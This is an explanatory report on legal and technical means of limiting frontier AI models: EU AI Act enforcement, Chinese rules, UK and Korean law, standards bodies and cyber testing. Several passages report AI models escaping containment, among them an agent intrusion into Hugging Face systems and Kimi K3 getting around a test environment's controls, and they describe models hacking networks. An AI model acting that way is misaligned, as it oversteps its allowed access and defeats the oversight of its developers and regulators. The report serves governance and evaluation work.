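Christoph describes the Commission's powers as a ladder, with withdrawal as the most extreme measure, but the Commission doesn't always have to use the milder ones first. Article 93 allows a withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate" and doesn't explicitly require an evaluation beforehand. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond, though the Commission can act sooner if the matter is urgent. A court would probably still ask why a milder measure wasn't enough.

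One clause of Article 93 lets the Commission make a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it oddly omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. If a provider neglects its cybersecurity, the Commission may therefore need to evaluate the model before it can demand a specific fix, though it can still fine the provider for the breach.

The fines are much larger than those in American state laws. A company with $50 billion in turnover could owe:

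0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

That is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation and about 11 days of the company's revenue. The limit is weaker for a fast-growing company. If its revenue has tripled since the previous financial year, the maximum fine is 1% of its current annual revenue.

### The first four months of enforcement

The duties for new models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

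During the year without enforcement, the Commission relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was still under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said it would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

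The Hugging Face intrusion became public less than two weeks before that date. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

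The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find problems that companies don't report.

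By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

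As far as is publicly known, the Office had not evaluated a model under Article 92, restricted one or fined a provider by early December. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and information requests are a sensible place to start. But the Commission's record with other technology laws suggests that the later steps could take years, by which time a frontier model may be obsolete. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms, but fined no platform in the first year. It fined X two years after opening the case.

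The Office also has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk reports that in November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers claim about their compute and test results. Building that capacity seems at least as urgent as larger fines, because the Office can't penalise a false answer it doesn't recognise.

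### What the Digital Omnibus changed

EU legislators amended the AI Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The law kept the 10²⁵ threshold and the enforcement steps for models. Its best-known change delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028.

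The amendment also put the AI Office in sole charge of most AI products, such as ChatGPT, that are made by the same company as the underlying model. For these products, the Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to keep documents and impose repeated penalties until it cooperates. These powers are broader than its powers over models, but they enforce the rules on products. Until the high-risk rules begin, they mainly enforce duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI and bans on certain practices.

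The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls for "adequate" staff and money for the AI Office but gives no figure. The Office now has to supervise the extra products as well, which could make the shortage worse.

### How the Code of Practice works

Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, gives providers a procedure for deciding. Its safety and security chapter is a more detailed version of the safety frameworks that developers had already begun to write.

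A company that signs the chapter must write a framework and send it to the AI Office. The framework must cover at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers all four, while Anthropic has to address cyberattacks outside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

For each risk, the company normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then decides which tier would be unacceptable without more safeguards, and leaves a margin for error. Suppose a company decides that this tier starts when a model can break into a well-defended test network in 10% of attempts. Its model succeeds in 8%, but the company thinks better prompting could add 3 percentage points. It should treat the model as being at 11%, and add safeguards or hold the model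 back.

The company promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also send the Office a report on each model, usually by the time of release, and must generally have independent evaluators test the model.

The obvious weakness is that the company chooses the tiers. Another developer could set its threshold at 30% and continue with the same model. It would have to justify that figure to the AI Office, which makes the code stronger than a purely voluntary framework. But the Office would need good evidence to show that 30% was too high, and evaluation science is often not advanced enough to produce it.

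The code is more precise about incidents. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face intrusion did little damage, so OpenAI could argue that it wasn't a serious incident. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks, and calls for a first report on them within five days.

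Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the law. Christoph reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while other providers can expect more requests and will have to give more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance; only a formal European standard can do that. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the law. Meta, for example, still has the duties in Article 55 and must find another way to show that it meets them.

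### Training abroad and internal deployment

The AI Act applies to a model sold in the EU even if the company trained it in Texas. The Commission can ask how the company trained it and assess risks that began during development. This gives the EU some influence over training abroad, but only because the company later sells the model there. A developer that never intends to offer a model in the EU is not its provider under the Act and doesn't have to notify the Commission.

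It is harder for the EU to restrict models that a company uses only internally. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers say the Act therefore doesn't cover testing. If they are right, it wouldn't cover the research model that OpenAI considers mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, but the exemption makes that doubtful unless the company cooperates.

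The Commission could argue that the exemption doesn't apply because it excludes testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. But the law defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape doesn't fit that definition well. A better argument relies on the preamble, which can help a court interpret the law's articles but can't override them. The preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It also treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If staff in a developer's Dublin office use an assistant built on an unreleased model, the Commission could argue that the developer has put it into service in the EU.

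GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion and went on general sale on 9 July. If OpenAI was already selling it in Europe at the time of the test, the exemption wouldn't cover the model's part in the test.

The Commission may not need to win this argument to get useful information. A company's failure to contain one model is evidence about how well it manages the risks of the models it already sells, which the law clearly covers. The questions about changes to risk assessment and security fit this approach. The approach could help the Commission improve a developer's general practices, but it wouldn't let the Commission stop a dangerous experiment in California.

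### A company willing to leave

The EU's influence also depends on how much a company wants to stay in its market. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion of its $50 billion annual revenue in the EU. Leaving would cost it $10 billion a year, much more than the maximum fine of $1.5 billion, so it would probably meet any demand that cost it $1 billion. But if complying meant weakening its model worldwide, at a cost of $15 billion, it would do better to leave.

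Most companies would look for a compromise before leaving the EU market, such as selling an older model there or releasing new ones several months late. Meta withheld some of its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU in 2024 because it considered the regulatory environment unpredictable. A company that left altogether could still owe a fine for earlier breaches, but the EU would struggle to collect it if the company had no European assets, since American courts generally don't enforce foreign governments' fines.

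Even a successful withdrawal would give Europe limited protection. European customers, including those who use the model to defend their networks, would lose access, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against European targets. A model that escaped from an American laboratory could also reach a server in Frankfurt. If the developer had published the weights, people could keep using copies they had already downloaded. The threat of exclusion is therefore more useful for obtaining information and better safeguards than for keeping a dangerous model out of Europe.

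Political pressure could make the Commission reluctant to carry out that threat. Tech Policy Press reports that the Trump administration has increasingly criticised the EU's digital rules, and that the Commission's announcement of an €890 million fine for Google added to the dispute. Blocking a leading American model would be far more provocative. But European officials also have reason to want some control of their own, because they have seen the US government switch off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening.

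### The Council of Europe and other regional bodies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union, with 46 member states, including the United Kingdom and Turkey. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it.

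The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can choose to apply the same rules or address the risks in other ways. This flexibility made it easier for countries with different legal systems to sign, but it means the convention doesn't impose one set of duties on frontier developers.

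The convention has broad exemptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under that exception, a government could decide that the convention covers a test like OpenAI's.

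Article 16 of the convention comes closest to limiting AI. Each country must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But the country makes that judgement itself, and the convention has no regulator that could block a model or fine a company. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Too few had done so by the end of 2025, although the EU and more than a dozen countries had signed.

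Other regional bodies have published guidance. The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in 2024, which encourages its members to develop AI and write national rules for it. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics the same year, and added one on generative AI in 2025. Neither organisation can use these documents to stop a company from training or releasing a model. Their members could agree on common conditions for selling models in their markets, as the EU has done, but they would have to pass laws to make them binding.

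## How China, the United Kingdom and other states can set limits

The European Union can influence American developers because they want to sell their models there. China has little such influence, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. But it has strong developers of its own, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and its government can put far more pressure on them than Brussels can put on OpenAI. The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan have fewer ways to influence frontier developers, and their laws use only some of those ways.

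### What Chinese law covers

China has no general AI law, as 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November, and regulates AI through narrower rules instead. The most important rules for chatbots are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They require a company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. Registration is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company that can't complete it can't safely launch.

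The details of the assessment come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The company checks its training data and then asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Most of the risks on the committee's list concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could still pass easily.

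Once a service is running, officials can inspect it and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. If the company refuses to fix a violation, or the violation is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked. But Article 2 exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a Chinese company had run OpenAI's July test with an unreleased model, these rules wouldn't have applied.

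A newer set of rules does cover research. On 3 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on ethics review, which apply to AI research and development that may endanger public order, life or health, among other things. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a review works like this:

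1. The project's leader submits a plan that describes the algorithms, the data, the risks and what to do in an emergency.
2. The organisation's own ethics committee, or an outside review centre, approves the project, asks for changes or rejects it, normally within 30 days. One of its criteria is whether users can control the system and intervene in its operation.
3. If the project is on a government list of high-risk activities, experts chosen by the authorities check the committee's decision.
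4. The committee reviews the project again, generally at least once a year, or every six months for high-risk projects. It can suspend or terminate the work.

On paper, China's trial AI ethics measures could stop a training run before it starts, which no American state law or EU rule clearly allows. They could also cover internal deployment, since using a model to build its successor counts as AI research. In practice, companies appoint most of the committees that review them, and the measures set no threshold for compute or dangerous capability. According to *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026), the high-risk list includes systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect their behaviour or health, as well as models that can sway public opinion. A frontier model might therefore get an expert review for its influence on opinion, with much less attention to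 its hacking ability.

Standards add more detail but do little to limit AI development. China had written nearly 200 key AI standards by August (闫 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). Many national standards are only recommendations, though a regulator can make companies follow them by using them in its assessments. A mandatory standard from 2025 requires companies to label AI-generated content. Like the security assessment, it governs what a model produces but does not limit the model's capabilities.

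### Direct orders to companies

Chinese officials can also act without a rule on AI. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the cyberspace regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In September 2025, the same regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Officials could presumably tell a developer to stop a training run in the same way, and few Chinese companies would refuse.

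The state also helps pay for data centres and decides where companies may build them, so it could direct computing power away from a developer. This works less well when the chips are abroad. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they use through offshore partners. Beijing can pressure the company renting those chips, but the host country's government is the one that can switch them off.

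Officials would also have to know that a model was dangerous and agree on who should act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes authority over AI as divided among many bodies, including the cyberspace regulator, the planning agency, several ministries and the army. This division could delay a decision, but probably not for long if the country's top leaders wanted one.

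| Chinese power | Status | Can it stop training? | Can it stop internal deployment? | Can it stop a public service? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Measures of 2023 | In force | No, though they regulate the training data of public services | No | Yes |
| Ethics review measures of April 2026 | In force on a trial basis | Yes, if a committee decides to | Probably, when the use is part of research | Only indirectly |
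| National standards | Some mandatory, many recommended | No | No | Only through the rules that apply them |
| Direct orders | Informal | Yes, in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes, in practice |

China has also begun to control exports of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on new controls in October 2026 and concluded that they didn't mean the end of open-weight models. Like the American controls on Fable 5, the Chinese controls would do little to stop a dangerous domestic experiment.

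### What Beijing has announced

On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. According to *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026), the government will also write safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI. It wants companies to disclose risks and report incidents, and it plans to review its rules regularly and replace those that no longer fit the technology.

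The phrase "whole life cycle" could matter a lot to frontier developers, because it would naturally include training and internal use. But Wang specified no date, threshold or power to stop a model. The law might also be fairly lenient, because Wang promised reasonable transition periods for new rules and "sandboxes" where companies can experiment under lighter supervision.

The promise isn't new either. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that the agency had already said on 31 July that it would speed up the law, and the government first put an AI law in its legislative plan in 2023. Several groups of scholars have written drafts. One group at Nanjing University proposed a short law of general principles that would leave the details to later regulations, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). If Beijing chose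 that approach, any limit on frontier models would have to wait for those regulations.

China's official guidance is already more specific about loss of control than its law. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework, which included the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A second version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that this version isn't binding but may show which standards come next. In May 2026, the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines asking developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. These goals are sensible, but developers can decide for themselves how much improvement is enough.

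### The Qiushi essay and other opinions

*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青, 2026), an essay published on 16 November in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, attracted far more attention abroad. The essay, written under the name Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals people don't expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing wants governments to draw red lines that nobody may cross and to keep AI under human control.

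According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Party officials read the journal for guidance, but the warning about survival is one sentence in a long essay about international governance, much of which criticises American export controls and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing doesn't define the red lines or call for slower development, and proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

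An earlier commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, was more explicit. Writing about the Hugging Face intrusion, 钟 (2026) urged leading companies to be careful and install guardrails, but rejected the idea that people should refuse to develop AI. Chinese officials and commentators seem to take loss of control seriously without concluding that progress should slow down.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called in September for laws covering AI research and development as well as its use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His reasons were mostly foreign espionage, cyberattacks and threats to the political system, so the law he has in mind may have little to do with models that escape their developers' control. A report for the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the cyberspace regulator, came closer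 to proposing a limit. It suggested international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models, according to AI Safety in China. The report is expert advice that no government has to follow.

How Beijing treats automated AI research will be a good test of these warnings. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If China's leaders share Qing's fear of an intelligence explosion, a red line would have to cover projects like this. They can already examine Zhipu's project under the ethics review measures.

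### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has one of the world's leading AI testing institutes, but no law lets anyone stop a frontier model because of its test results. Companies give the AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily, and the institute can't demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of one of the institute's test environments, The Straits Times reported, and no British official could order Moonshot to do anything about it.

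The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised to change this with "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, the government repeated the aim more cautiously in the King's Speech that July. Ministers talked about turning the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties, but then postponed the bill and considered a broader one that would also deal with copyright. By the end of 2025 they had published no draft, and in late 2026 the UK was still collecting voluntary pledges, such as the Dumfries House Principles, from developers.

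The government does have some older powers that it could use against a developer.

| Law | What it allows | Why it rarely fits a frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection law | The regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data and fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover | The company must have misused personal data |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a service up to 10% of worldwide revenue and ask a court to block it | It concerns illegal content and harm to children, and doesn't cover every chatbot |
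| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Ministers can block or reverse the sale of a company or sensitive technology | It requires a deal |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Ministers can make emergency regulations that prohibit an activity or seize property | It requires an emergency that has begun or is about to |

The last of these is the closest thing the UK has to a power to stop training. If a model in a British data centre were about to disable the electricity grid, ministers could probably order the operator to shut it down. They would have to show that existing laws weren't enough, and the regulations would last at most 30 days, or less if Parliament didn't approve them. No government had used this power by the end of 2025, not even during the pandemic. It would be hard to use against a model that might become dangerous in six months.

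The UK lacks powers partly because the previous government set up the institute as a research body in 2023 and said it wouldn't rush to regulate. Companies could share unreleased models with the institute knowing that a bad result wouldn't lead to a ban, and they might share less if it became a regulator. However, voluntary access is least reliable when a company has something to hide, which is when the public most needs the test. A legal duty to provide access would fix this, even if ministers left the decision to block a model to another body.

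The UK also has economic and diplomatic reasons not to legislate. It wants American companies to build data centres and hire researchers there, and the Trump administration dislikes foreign rules on American technology. But a British law would reach one important developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Parliament could regulate what the staff there do even if the chips they use are in the United States. Google could respond by moving the work to California, but it would risk losing researchers who don't want to move.

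### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers most kinds of AI and places special safety duties on developers of very large models. The government set the threshold by decree at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, with further conditions on how advanced the model is and how serious its risks are. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

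These duties could apply to training, but a developer doesn't need the ministry's permission to train or release a model. The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 13 seconds. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

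The threshold has the same weakness as California's and would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The Korean government can fix this more easily than most governments because it can change the threshold by decree, without going back to the National Assembly. Raising the fine would require a new law.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, has no compute threshold and no penalties. It directs companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate when AI research or use violates people's rights and then offer guidance or advice. In October 2025, for example, officials asked OpenAI to keep its video generator, Sora 2, from infringing the copyright of Japanese anime and games. A company that cares about its reputation in Japan may well comply with such a request. But a company might refuse to delay its work if it believed it would lose the lead in AI, and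 this law gives the government no way to make it wait.

### What gives a state influence

A state can influence frontier AI through the developers based there, its place in the chip supply chain, or access to a market that companies don't want to lose.

| State | Developers | Chip supply chain | Market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Several close to the frontier | Its own chips, which are weaker than the best foreign ones | Huge, but largely closed to American models |
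| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's headquarters | Processor designs from Arm | Medium-sized |
| South Korea | National companies behind the frontier | Most of the world's high-bandwidth memory | Medium-sized, with many paying users |
| Japan | National companies behind the frontier | Important manufacturing equipment and materials | Medium-sized |
| Netherlands | None at the frontier | The only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips | Small, but part of the EU's |
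| Taiwan | None at the frontier | Factories for most of the world's most advanced chips | Small |

A state has the most direct control over developers on its own soil. It can send inspectors to an office, question employees and stop an experiment that nobody outside the company has heard of. Only the United States and China have several frontier developers, so a limit that both accepted would cover most frontier development.

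A state with a place in the supply chain can influence companies everywhere, but only slowly and imprecisely. If South Korea stopped selling advanced memory, it could hold back the next generation of data centres around the world. Developers could still use the chips they already own, however, and the ban would hurt hospitals and weather forecasters as well as frontier laboratories. South Korea would also sacrifice one of its most valuable industries. This influence is therefore more useful for enforcing an agreement that several countries support than for stopping one dangerous model.

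A state's market power depends on the size of its market, so smaller states can increase theirs by acting together. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in South Korea and $1.5 billion in Japan, and meeting a Korean safety rule would cost it $2 billion a year. It would do better to leave South Korea. But if Japan adopted the same rule, the same $2 billion of work would satisfy both countries, while leaving both would cost the developer $2.5 billion, so it would have a reason to comply. This works only if the two rules are nearly identical. At present, South Korea has a threshold with a tiny fine, and Japan has neither.

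## How standards bodies, testing institutes and auditors make a limit checkable

South Korea's threshold depends on the number of operations used in training. OpenAI's Critical level depends on whether a model can break into well-defended systems, and Anthropic's research threshold depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Two people who measure these things with different methods can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, so standards bodies try to settle the method in advance. Testing institutes and independent evaluators then take the measurements, and auditors check whether a company's own account is accurate.

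### How a standard gets legal force

A technical standard begins as a document that nobody has to follow. A committee of experts, many of them employees of the companies concerned, drafts the text and revises it until enough national standards bodies vote for it. It gains legal force when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. The European Union has an unusually formal version of this process:

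1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards that match the requirements of a law.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes drafts, and national bodies comment and vote on them.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard, and the Commission reviews it against the law.
4. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
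5. A company that follows the listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities assume it meets the matching requirement unless they can show otherwise.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the last three steps for the AI Act. The presumption mainly changes who has to prove what. Suppose a law requires "appropriate" cybersecurity and a listed standard turns this into 40 controls. If a company can show it has all 40, a regulator who wants more has to explain why they fall short of the law. A company that ignores the standard can still comply, but it has to justify its own interpretation of "appropriate". Some committee documents create no presumption. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, for example, is purely informative.

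American laws refer to standards more loosely. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it substantially complies with guidance on generative AI from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks take account of national, international and industry standards, but doesn't require them to follow any particular one. A customer or insurer can go further and require a certificate as a condition of its contract.

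Standards bodies seldom decide how much danger is acceptable, though they can set numerical limits when the science supports them. NIST told federal agencies to stop creating digital signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys after 2013. It could choose that date because cryptographers could estimate fairly well how much computation breaking such a key would take. Nobody can convert a frontier model's test scores into expected deaths or damage with similar confidence, so AI standards mostly describe procedures.

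### What the main bodies have published

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. To be certified, a company must have a policy on AI, assess its risks and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. Anthropic was certified in January 2025. An outside certifier checks how a company is managed, but the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its own process.

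JTC 21's standards will carry more legal weight, but they are late. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission requested them in 2023 and expected them by August 2025, but the committee needed until 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The standards must then pass the Commission's review. EU legislators have postponed the high-risk rules that the standards are meant to support.

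Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated arguments among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, participation and governance. He also attributes the delay partly to requirements in the AI Act that no existing international standard covers. A complaint to the European Ombudsman questioned the committee's transparency and its mix of experts. The mix matters because companies that supply most of the experts would help write the tests they have to pass.

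A faster committee would not have helped much with frontier models. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) explains that these standards are for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For frontier models, the EU relies on its Code of Practice instead.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework groups a company's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models advise developers to decide how much risk they would accept, but leave the amount to them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with developers and takes part in the government's classified testing. CAISI can't block a release itself, but its findings can have serious consequences when an office with legal power relies on them. The Commerce Department, for example, cited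 CAISI's evaluation to defend the June order against Fable 5.

Frontier developers have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum's reports compare ways to test for dangerous capabilities, choose thresholds and design safeguards. Its members know more about these problems than most regulators do, but they have not agreed on a common threshold, which would bind them all.

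| Body | What its documents cover | Does any contain a number or test that would stop a frontier model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC | How a company manages AI | No, the company chooses its own risk criteria |
| CEN-CENELEC's joint committee | High-risk uses of AI in the EU | No, and the current work is not about frontier models |
| NIST and CAISI | Risk management, misuse and testing methods | Not in their public guidance, which is voluntary |
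| Frontier Model Forum | Members' methods for testing, thresholds and safeguards | No, each member sets its own |

Some evaluators have started to write narrower standards for their own work. METR's *Careers* page mentions two that the group contributed to, STREAM and AEF-1. STREAM lists what a developer should report about an evaluation so that outsiders can judge it. This is a modest but useful step, because readers can't interpret a score without knowing how many attempts the model had or what tools it could use.

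The tests that can stop a model from being used are still the developers' own. OpenAI, for example, had an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block the model's internal use. At present OpenAI writes the test, chooses the pass mark and grades the result. A standards body could make such a test a common requirement.

### The UK institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

Government testing institutes can provide a second opinion. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network that evaluators let a model attack). The institute had planted a weak path in its earlier ranges but not in this one, so a model had to find its own way in.

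Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
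| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence about this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would manage such a streak only about one time in twenty:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

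Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports two important limits on the result. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's staff might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack, though the fastest run took just over five hours and could have happened overnight.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and the institute thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach Critical either by being able to break into "many" hardened systems or through a new kind of attack on a hardened target. A test on one simulated network can't show the first. It is good evidence for the second, although the setup error makes it less clear how hardened the network was.

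Irregular, a private security company, had reached a different conclusion about one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The institute and Irregular used different targets, so both findings may be right. But a rule that depends on the word "hardened" would have allowed GPT-6 Astra under Irregular's evaluation and perhaps stopped it under the institute's.

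A good standard could prevent some of this by specifying which defences the network has, whether people respond to alarms, what access the model starts with and how long it may try. The time limit alone could decide the result. With a limit of 24 hours, the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would have succeeded, but at least half of the GPT-6 Astra runs would have failed.

The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, for instance if someone steals its weights, but it doesn't show whether the public version is safe enough to sell. For that, evaluators have to test the safeguards too. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once with a probability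 of:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts users it considers risky, so an attacker might not get ten attempts. But the institute's result and OpenAI's refusal rate measure different things, and a regulator deciding on a release would need both.

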